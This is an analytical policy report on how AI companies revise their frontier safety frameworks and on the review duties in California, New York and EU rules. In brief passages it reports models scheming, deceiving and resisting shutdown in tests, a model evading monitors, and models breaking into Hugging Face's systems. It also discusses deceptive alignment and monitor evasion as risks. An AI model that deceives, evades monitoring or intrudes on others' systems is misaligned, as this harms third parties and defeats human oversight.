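| Microsoft, 2026 version | February 2026 | 12 | Discuss improvements at least every twelve months | "Regulatory obligations", for the longer interval |

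xAI missed its three-month target by 102 days. Google DeepMind met its promise of a yearly update with five months to spare. Microsoft should have held discussions by August 2025 and again by February 2026, but a discussion leaves no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell whether either took place. The yearly reviews that Google DeepMind and Microsoft now promise do not fall due until 2027.

The other promises, to review a framework "periodically" or "continuously", set no deadline, so a company can't break them. xAI's promise to update before "major new capabilities" is a little firmer, but xAI decides which capabilities are major.

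### xAI's missed date

In its first draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". Ten days later, xAI (2025) issued a second draft that repeated the sentence. The second draft was literally an updated version, but its one material change was to let Grok, xAI's model, answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find. xAI probably didn't think this draft kept the promise, since it made the promise again.

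xAI's three-month deadline passed on 10 May. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the Midas Project had noticed xAI missing it. The main practical benefit of the date was that it gave a watchdog something definite to report. It did not make xAI hurry, and the final text took another three months.

In the meantime, xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company had not publicly disclosed any safety testing for it. The draft framework would not have covered Grok 4 anyway, because it applied only to "future models not currently in development", and xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024.

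In the February draft, xAI promised to have both its own staff and "qualified external red teams" attack Grok's safeguards. xAI (2025) dropped this promise from the final text, published on 20 August, and did not restore it in either of the later versions. The August text cites third-party assessments of how well xAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, but those assessments did not test whether the models' safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

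xAI also made its plans for emergencies less firm. In the draft, it said that if it learned of an imminent threat, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, shut down a dangerous system and investigate afterwards. In the August text, each of these became something that it "may" do. It also dropped the rule that safeguards are adequate only if a model's results fall within the stated thresholds.

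Other parts of the August text were stronger. It greatly extended its scope to cover xAI's current models, and it set two actual thresholds. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The draft had given example figures for eleven thresholds, and xAI adopted only the MASK figure. That threshold was not very demanding, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

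xAI has never published an account of its changes, so nobody outside the company knows why it dropped external testing of safeguards. It may have found such tests uninformative, which would be a legitimate reason, or it may simply not have wanted the obligation. The August revision was substantive, with changes in both directions, but there is no basis for calling it evidence-tracking.

The next two revisions followed the law closely. On 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, xAI (2025) renamed the document and declared that it complied with the new law. It also adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the threshold for human harm from more than 100 deaths to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A legal deadline caused this change, which strengthened the framework.

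Six months later, xAI (2026) rewrote the framework in the language of the EU code. It added harmful manipulation as a risk and promised a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year. But it removed both numerical thresholds, and instead promised to decide whether each risk was "acceptable", with a margin of security that it did not quantify. An incident may now lead to a new evaluation of the model, but xAI no longer promises to update the framework itself in response.

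One change in the June text does look like a response to evidence. In December, xAI wrote that its models were still worse at cyberattacks than a human professional, and that it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. In June, it warned that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it described filters, monitoring of models in use, and tests of whether attackers could get around its safeguards. The safeguards became stronger when the facts changed, as they should have. But xAI cited no test results and removed the name of the cybersecurity benchmark it had been using, so readers cannot tell what convinced it.

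### Google DeepMind's new risks

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework four days before the Seoul commitments and aimed to have it fully in operation by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024). When it released version 2.0, the company reported that it had revised the framework as a result of using it to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). This experience counts as evidence about safeguards, and it helped shape the content of the revision. But the company published version 2.0 in the week before the summit, so the timing was probably due to the deadline.

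Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced an approach to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0 (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a large enough scale to cause severe harm.

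*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the manipulation threshold to Google DeepMind's own research on how generative AI manipulates people. New research is a good reason to add a risk, although the framework calls the threshold "exploratory" and the research "nascent". However, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Both companies had access to much the same published research, so they probably disagreed about the purpose of a framework for severe harm rather than about what models could do.

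The provisions on misalignment more plausibly follow evidence. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) connected them to tests in which recent models had schemed and deceived to achieve their goals. Google DeepMind did not make this connection. Flynn and colleagues wrote only of "potential future scenarios" in which models might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. In version 3.0, the company extended its safety reviews to large internal uses of models that can accelerate AI research, because a misaligned model could do damage without being released to the public.

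The separate section on misalignment in version 3.0 was "illustrative only". It described two levels of danger, neither of which obliged the company to do anything. At the first, a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. At the second, this remains true even when someone is monitoring the model's written reasoning.

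Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, strengthened the first level by requiring the company to periodically assess the risks of any model that reaches it, including risks from use inside the company. But it also removed the second level. A model that could evade monitoring would still meet the first level's definition, so the company would have to assess it, but no stronger requirement would apply. In the changelog, the company says only that it "incorporated" the old section into another one. Later in 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model could sometimes evade monitors when told to, so the capability described in the removed level was no longer hypothetical.

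Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels" for models that could cause significant but not severe harm, which take effect before the main thresholds. Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security against misuse to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had done the opposite, excluding more insiders from the threats its own standard covers. Google DeepMind said it aimed to notice lesser risks sooner, but it cited no finding that had prompted the change.

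*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, considers the update an improvement overall. It criticises the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement. The section is three sentences long and names no person or committee.

### A threshold without a number

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework changed a few words in its first threshold for AI research. In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.1 kept the new wording.

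The "2x" was only an example, so removing it would not normally be a material change on its own. The other two edits better support calling this a weakening.

The first change removes the word "can". A model that could speed up research, but that nobody has yet used to do so, met the old definition but does not meet the new one. The company can therefore wait until the speed-up has happened. Anthropic's threshold also covers a speed-up that Anthropic only expects, and on that basis it declared the threshold met in November 2026.

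The second is the change of baseline from the fixed years 2020 to 2024 to "historical rates", which can include more recent and faster years. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 1.5 units a year in 2025 and 2026. The average over the seven years is 1.14, so doubling it takes a rate of 2.29 instead of 2. The more gradually AI speeds up research, the further the baseline can rise with it.

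Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict treatment. This is fair in one respect, because it is easier to establish whether people have used a model to accelerate research than whether they could. But the new threshold is vaguer about how much acceleration counts, and a reader of the announcement would expect it to be more precise. Zhu classes the change as partly announced.

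Google DeepMind cited no evidence for the new wording. It might have found a single multiple misleading, since progress in AI is hard to reduce to one rate. A number is still useful to outsiders. METR could compare Anthropic's private figures with a doubling because Anthropic had specified one. Anyone attempting the same for Google DeepMind, even with full access to its data, would first have to decide what "substantially" means.

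The same revision allowed the company to take competitors' weaker safeguards into account, and OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. The similarity suggests that the company was following its rivals at least as much as any evidence about risk. Flynn and colleagues do not mention this change.

### From updating to reviewing

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year". In version 3.1, it changed "updated" to "reviewed". The new version's changelog lists six changes, but not this one.

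The old promise was easy to check because updates are public. Under the new one, a year without a new version won't show whether the company kept its promise. The company kept the old, stricter promise once, by publishing the same document that replaced it.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that has to update every year may make cosmetic revisions just to meet the deadline, and the old wording was inconsistent, since it also said that the company "may" update its thresholds "where necessary". But the company could have promised to publish the result of each review, including a decision to change nothing. It has recorded smaller things, such as in March 2025, when it added a page to version 2.0 to report that it had corrected a link.

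### Meta and Microsoft

Meta edited its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, then published no other revision until version 2 in April 2026. Version 2 has a new name, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and more additions than any other revision in Zhu's study.

Meta's switch from withholding high-risk models to deploying them with safeguards weakens its framework less than the changelog's wording suggests. Under the old framework, Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate. The new one requires more proof, because Meta now needs "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks.

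No known review date explains why Meta revised the framework in April. California's law may have contributed, but it had already been in force for more than three months, so it does not explain the timing either. The changelog entry on high-risk models describes the change but includes no test result or other reason for it, so it is hard to tell whether this part of the revision tracked evidence.

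Microsoft revised its framework almost exactly a year after the first version, and the law clearly affected the revision. To match its legal obligations, the company moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions of how to improve the framework.

Microsoft is still free to hold the discussion more than once a year. But the new rules, which were meant to make companies review their frameworks regularly, required only half the frequency it had already promised, and it responded by halving its own. It cited no evidence that half-yearly discussions were too frequent. Suppose each discussion led to a new version of the framework after three months of drafting, and capabilities doubled every six months. Between the cutoff for a version's evidence and that version's replacement, capabilities would grow 2.8-fold under the old schedule and 5.7-fold under the new one.

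## Annual review duties in California law and the EU code of practice

Microsoft's new twelve-month review interval matches those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks. It made the frameworks mandatory because some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or inadequate to protect the public.

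SB 53 became a transparency law fairly late, in July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The change followed the recommendations of a working group convened by Governor Newsom. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets each large developer write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, but requires the developer to follow them. Keeping those thresholds up to date therefore depends mostly on the developer's own reviews.

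### What the two texts require

SB 53's review duty applies to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to companies that sign it. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones.

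| | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | At least once a year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the EU market |
| Event trigger | Only those that the developer chooses to name | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it, or will do so |
| Content of the review | Not specified | Whether the framework suits the risks, now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it |
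| Duty to update | "As appropriate" | Keep the framework current and at least state of the art |
| Explanation | A justification for a material modification | A changelog of how and why, with every update |
| Recipient and deadline | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days of approval |

The EU code gives three examples of reasonable grounds for an early assessment. The company may be about to change how it develops models in a way that would make their risks unacceptable. A serious incident or near miss may suggest that the risks are already unacceptable. The risks may also have changed, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

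Incidents involving another company's models also count if the models are similar. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, other signatories with similar models had reason to ask whether their own frameworks were still adequate. But each company decides for itself whether an incident elsewhere reveals an unacceptable risk in its own models, and does not have to announce that it considered the question.

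Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and give their assumptions. This could make a review much more informative. If a company forecast that a model would reach the next level in 2028, and one did in 2026, the reviewers would know that their understanding of the risk was out of date. The code does not require them to make this comparison, but the framework should contain the information they need for it.

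"State of the art" is a firmer standard than California's "as appropriate", though it depends on the rest of the industry. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the code, defines the term as going beyond best practice. Best practice means whatever providers accept as working best. If the leading developers all loosened the same safeguard, the standard a review has to apply might fall too.

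California has a second scheduled duty, which may produce more useful evidence than the annual review. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

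New York also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish material modifications, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature replaced much of the act's original text with text from California's law and, as Morrison Foerster notes, cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks.

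### One review, step by step

Suppose a developer subject to both texts published its California framework on 1 January 2026 and put its first model on the EU market on 1 March 2026. Its first round of reviews might go like this:

1. Counting from publication, the California review is due by 1 January 2027. The EU assessment is due by 1 March 2027, unless an incident or a new capability brings it forward. The company can do both at once.
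2. Staff examine the framework. For the EU, they check whether it suits the company's models and whether the company has followed it, and they plan how to fix any failures that might recur. For California, they decide what to examine.
3. They recommend raising a threshold so that fewer models need strong safeguards. The company's leaders approve the change on Monday 1 February 2027, and it applies immediately.
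4. The company gives the AI Office the full text by Monday 8 February.
5. It publishes the new text and a justification by 3 March.

Nobody outside the company has a right to object before the new threshold applies. The company could release a model under the new threshold in February, before the public had seen the change, though it would have to publish a summary of that model's risk assessment. Afterwards, the AI Office can question a signatory about its framework, and California's Attorney General can sue.

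SB 53 also protects employees who report their employer to the Attorney General, if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken the law. They may be the only people who could know that a review never took place.

If the staff in the example decide that nothing needs to change, the company has nothing to publish. California does not require it to announce that it has done a review. In the EU, it has to send the AI Office the framework and any updates, but not the assessment. The office can, however, ask to see records of key decisions about risk.

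Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, several senior people, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness, can propose changes to the framework, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates are necessary. It also chooses what the annual assessment considers, such as new laws, changes in capability and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Material updates then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland.

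Lawyers are a sensible choice for a legal compliance document. They are likely to notice a change in the law, but they depend on colleagues to tell them when a test result has made a threshold obsolete.

### What counts as material

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", the term that determines when a company has to justify a change. Zhu observes that the term applies to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu's own test of materiality applies to each commitment. A company could therefore weaken one of forty commitments and decide that it had not materially modified the framework.

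SB 53 also sets no minimum content for a justification. One sentence might be enough if it is not misleading, and the law excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law does not specify when the first year begins. OpenAI counts from the date the law took effect, which makes its first California assessment due by 1 January 2027.

The EU code requires an explanation for every update, so a company cannot avoid the changelog by calling a change immaterial. But the event trigger depends on whether something has "materially" undermined the framework, and the glossary does not define that word either. The five business days run from when an update is "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The company therefore has some control over when the five days start.

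New York may be the first to settle some of these questions. Its law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the regulator can consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, define what counts as a material modification or require the list of individual changes that Zhu proposes.

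There is also a gap in California's penalties. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if a large developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Skipping the annual review is not on the list of violations that carry penalties. But a company that promises a yearly review in its framework, as OpenAI does, would break the framework by skipping one, and so could face a penalty. xAI is harder to penalise for missing the same legal deadline because it promises only to review its framework "periodically". The Attorney General might have to argue that a framework nobody has reviewed for a year is no longer a compliant document.

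### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that the new Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary (Anthropic called the latter a statement of what best practice should be). By July 2026 the compliance document had gone through four versions, and Zhu reproduces its changelog:

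| Version | Date | Changes | Related version of the voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version | – |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Risk levels revised in all four categories; early levels for harmful manipulation added | 3.0, six days earlier |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Thresholds for AI research and novel weapons revised; terminology | 3.1 to 3.3, between 13 and 67 days earlier |
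| 2 | 24 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; terminology | 3.4, 16 days earlier |

The sequence suggests that Anthropic revises the legal document in response to changes in its voluntary policy. All three revisions came shortly after such a change. Anthropic made them within seven months of the law taking effect, well before an annual review was due, so the review date is very unlikely to have caused any of them. The revisions may still have tracked evidence, to the extent that the changes to the voluntary policy did.

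The changelog gives little explanation for the changes. For version 1.1, Anthropic attributed changes to every risk category to its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", without naming a threat or a result. For version 2, it said the new AI research threshold was needed to match the voluntary policy. A reader who wants to know why this legally required threshold changed therefore has to consult the voluntary policy.

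The changes are even harder to check, because the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal where Anthropic hosts the framework when Zhu collected the documents. Outsiders could read Anthropic's description of what it had changed but could not compare the texts. The legally required framework therefore has a poorer public history than the voluntary policy it accompanies, for which Anthropic keeps old versions available and provides redlines for most revisions.

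SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its safety commitments, which makes a completely secret retreat unlawful. But it does not require the company to keep the old text online, and without that text readers must rely on the company's account of what changed. Zhu found that revisions became no easier to follow after the law took effect. This is in tension with Anthropic's argument for the law in December, when it wrote that SB 53 ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The AI Office should be better placed to follow revisions, because it is entitled to an unredacted copy of each update.

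### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance document on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is OpenAI's official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which document had served as its legal framework until then.

OpenAI's compliance document lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, although OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI very probably included manipulation because of the law, since it still argues that monitoring after release deals with such risks better than testing models beforehand. The commitment is slight. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for manipulation, although it sets three for each of the other categories.

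The compliance document also includes a scheduled review of the reports that OpenAI writes for the EU about individual models. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can leave a report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exception for new releases avoids duplicated work. But at a company that launches models often, it could also mean that scheduled updates rarely happen and new evidence about an older model is not added to a report until the next launch.

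### Which promises are now binding

Some duties have moved from the older policies into the compliance documents. Zhu found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments on security audits, that these reappeared in the compliance framework, and that Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two changes. GovAI noticed that the same revision dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explanation. According to Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments, the compliance framework covers all of these.

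Moving a commitment from the main policy to a company's official framework may strengthen it legally. California can penalise a company for failing to comply with its framework, so a promise about security audits probably carries more weight there than in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which begins by describing itself as voluntary. Zhu groups a relocated commitment with the weakened ones, which makes sense for a reader who follows only the main policy.

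Many of Anthropic's most demanding promises remain in its voluntary policy, including its public risk reports, its dated safety roadmap and its conditional promises to delay a model. GovAI considers the information in the risk reports broadly similar to that in the regular summaries SB 53 requires for the state, but those summaries are confidential. If Anthropic stopped publishing the risk reports, the public would lose this information, though the state might still receive much of it.

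OpenAI divides its promises in much the same way. In the compliance document, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards appears only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reasonably explains that it has two documents because its own approach goes beyond the law in places and may use different definitions. A company that risked a penalty for breaking any ambitious promise might well stop making such promises.

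The disadvantage is that the legal duty to review and justify changes may apply only to the less ambitious document, the one a developer designates as its legal framework. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The company explained the decision at length, but SB 53 probably did not require it to, because the company had designated a different document as its legal framework. The law may still cover voluntary policies, since it defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that they fit that description. Its ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

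### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, neither California's Attorney General nor the European Commission appears to have brought a case over a framework revision or commented publicly on one.

xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 looks like the most obvious candidate. xAI uses a single document for its safety policy and its legal compliance, so it cannot argue that the changes were to a voluntary policy. The revision removed both of its numerical thresholds, which is hard to describe as immaterial. If the change was material, a justification was due by 30 July. Zhu, whose study dates from September, found no account of the revision of any kind. xAI may have published one that Zhu missed, or may have judged that the framework as a whole had not materially changed. If it signed the EU code's safety chapter, it also owed the AI Office a changelog, which the public would not necessarily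 see.

In Europe, the lack of enforcement is partly deliberate. The European Commission promised that for a year from 2 August 2025, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It also stresses that the code creates no obligations of its own. A signatory that skipped its annual assessment would lose an easy way of showing that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act itself.

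California had no such grace period. Beginning on 1 January 2027, its Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year. These summaries may give the first official indication of whether anyone has complained about a missed review or an unjustified change.

### Reviewing the rules themselves

Both texts must themselves be reviewed on a schedule. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments" and recommend whether to update three of SB 53's definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department reports to the legislature, and only the legislature can change the law. As of early December, the department did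 not appear to have published its first assessment, which was not due for almost four more weeks.

These definitions need regular attention because two of them depend on a fixed amount of computing power, and a fixed threshold can become too low or too high. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter had drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies, but in 2025 they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

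In 2026, however, the clearest evidence of a problem with SB 53 concerned a definition that the department does not have to review. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's models, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. A company has to report a "critical safety incident", which generally means one that involves death, injury or catastrophic damage. The only other incidents that count are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hack that physically harms nobody can easily fall outside this definition.

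The department may also lack some of the best evidence. The confidential summaries about internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows the office to pass incident reports to other state agencies, but has no such provision for the summaries.

The EU code has a slower schedule. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. If capabilities double every six months, they grow sixteenfold between reviews. The chairs had suggested a two-year cycle to make the rules predictable for companies, but they also wanted emergency updates for rare and exceptional cases. The European Commission's published description of the review process mentions a possible "streamlined process" for updates but no emergency procedure. The chairs also warned that nobody at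 the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments, and recommended a dedicated unit. Without one, even an emergency procedure might start late.

California politicians have made two proposals before the department's deadline, and both go well beyond the three definitions that the department has to review. On 18 November 2026, the Governor announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow the development of AI.

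## The review dates in the EU AI Act

The code of practice fills in the details of the EU's AI Act, which has its own review dates. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, and systems for high-risk uses must meet safety requirements. Article 112 requires the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, to review some parts of the Act every year and others every few years. The Commission published its first yearly review more than nine months late. Thirteen days before it was published, the EU's institutions had agreed on the Act's first amendments, which came from a separate process.

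### Who reviews what, and who can change it

The table gives the main dates from the European Commission's *Article 112*, along with the way the EU would act on each review.

| Part of the Act | Scheduled review | How the EU can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the high-risk list | Every year | Delegated act |
| Banned practices | Every year | New legislation |
| Area headings of the high-risk list, transparency duties, supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | New legislation |
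| Powers of the AI Office | By 2 August 2028 | New legislation |
| The Act as a whole | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | New legislation |
| Enforcement of the Act | By 2 August 2031 | New legislation |
| Computing-power threshold for general-purpose models | None of its own | Delegated act |

For new legislation, the Commission proposes an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must approve it. A delegated act is quicker because the Commission writes the rule, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension.

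The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act only if the use falls under one of the list's eight headings, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot add a heading or a ban by delegated act.

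The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The yearly reviews continue while the Commission holds this power.

After each yearly review, the Commission must send its findings to Parliament and the Council. It has to propose amendments only "if necessary", which leaves the decision largely to the Commission. This discretion matters more in the EU than it would in most countries, because Parliament cannot formally propose a law. If the Commission finds a gap and proposes nothing, Parliament can only press it to act. But once the Commission has proposed any amendment to the Act, Parliament and the Council can add others.

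### The first yearly review

The Act requires a review "once a year following the entry into force", so the first was due by August 2025. In June 2025, *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had postponed it until the autumn because new rules for general-purpose AI models were more urgent. In March 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a new date of April. The Commission issued the review on 20 May 2026.

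Technically, the review may not have been late. The Future of Life Institute lists 2 August 2026 as the date Article 112 took effect, so the article may not have bound the European Commission in 2025. The Commission does not use this argument. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the Act's monitoring as applying even before some of the rules do.

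The Commission also writes there that its next assessment is due in 2026 and that it will publish the findings once they are final. It did not appear to have published a second report by early December. If the year runs from August to August, the second deadline passed 73 days after the first report came out.

For the first review, the Commission asked the member states for their views in May and June 2025 and held a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July, which received 547 responses. It also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that collects reports of AI-related harm, mostly from the news.

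Most of the governments that took part thought it was too early to change anything. The bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk duties had not started. Just over 10% of respondents to the consultation proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. However, the Commission counted anyone who left those questions blank as content with the lists, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many respondents were satisfied.

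About 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,140, were relevant enough for closer study. Two-thirds of these concerned practices that the Act already bans or perhaps should ban. The Commission identified one "potential regulatory gap" from these incidents: AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The existing bans on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities do not cover an app that makes a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, because the app does not manipulate the victim into doing anything.

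The Commission recommended neither a law to close the gap nor any changes to the high-risk list. It marked other subjects for monitoring, including financial scams, political disinformation and chatbots that offer emotional support. The Act's schedule could delay a response to these chatbots. Most of them do not match any use on the high-risk list. If they do not fit under any of the list's eight headings either, the Commission cannot add them by delegated act, and it does not have to review the headings until August 2028.

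The Commission reasonably left the high-risk list unchanged, since no one had experience of how the duties worked. That would also have been true if the review had been on time, because the legislature had scheduled the first yearly review for a year before the high-risk duties were to start. The Commission was therefore always likely to find that it was too early to judge.

The evidence was also old. The Commission's incident data ended on 31 May 2025, almost a year before publication, and if AI capabilities double every six months, they roughly quadrupled over that period. Parts of the text were out of date too. The Commission wrote that it could evaluate the bans properly only after they had applied for at least a year, but by publication they had applied for more than fifteen months. It also described the amendments to the Act as still under negotiation, although digitalGOV's *The European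 Commission has published an annual report* (2026) dates the political agreement on them to 7 May.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission had proposed those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, while its first review was overdue. The European Parliament voted in favour on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The main high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August.

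These are the most important changes, with the reasons that the legislature gave in the law's preamble, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces:

| Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for uses on the high-risk list start on 2 December 2027, not 2 August 2026 | Weaker | Technical standards and national authorities were late |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, not 2 August 2027 | Weaker | The same |
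| Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level | Weaker | The old duty was a burden, especially for small companies |
| Fewer AI components count as safety components | Weaker | The old definition was unclear and risked covering too much |
| New ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Stronger | Such systems had become widespread |
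| The AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of more AI systems, with powers to inspect and fine | Stronger | Supervision should be coherent |

### Why the high-risk duties were late

Technical standards specify in detail how a company can meet the Act's general requirements. Without them, a company that makes software for screening job applicants, for example, would have to work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight, and could not be sure that a regulator would agree.

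Many countries were not ready either. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), only eight national contact points for the Act had been listed by March 2026, although the EU has 27 countries. The Commission was also behind, and in May it was still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, less than three months before the duties were due to start.

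The other cause was pressure to make European companies more competitive. Raposo connects the language of "simplification" and "burden reduction" around the Omnibus to Mario Draghi's call for a more competitive European economy. This pressure better explains the changes that have little to do with late standards, such as the looser duty on staff training. Companies and other stakeholders were less hostile to the Act than the political language suggests. In interviews for the policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), they were broadly positive about it and welcomed having one set of rules for the whole EU.

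The Commission originally proposed that the duties for uses on the high-risk list begin six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. The legislature removed the trigger based on standards and guidance and kept only the deadline.

A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around, and it stops the Commission from deciding when the duties start. But the date no longer depends on whether the standards exist. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the duties without them or postpone a second time.

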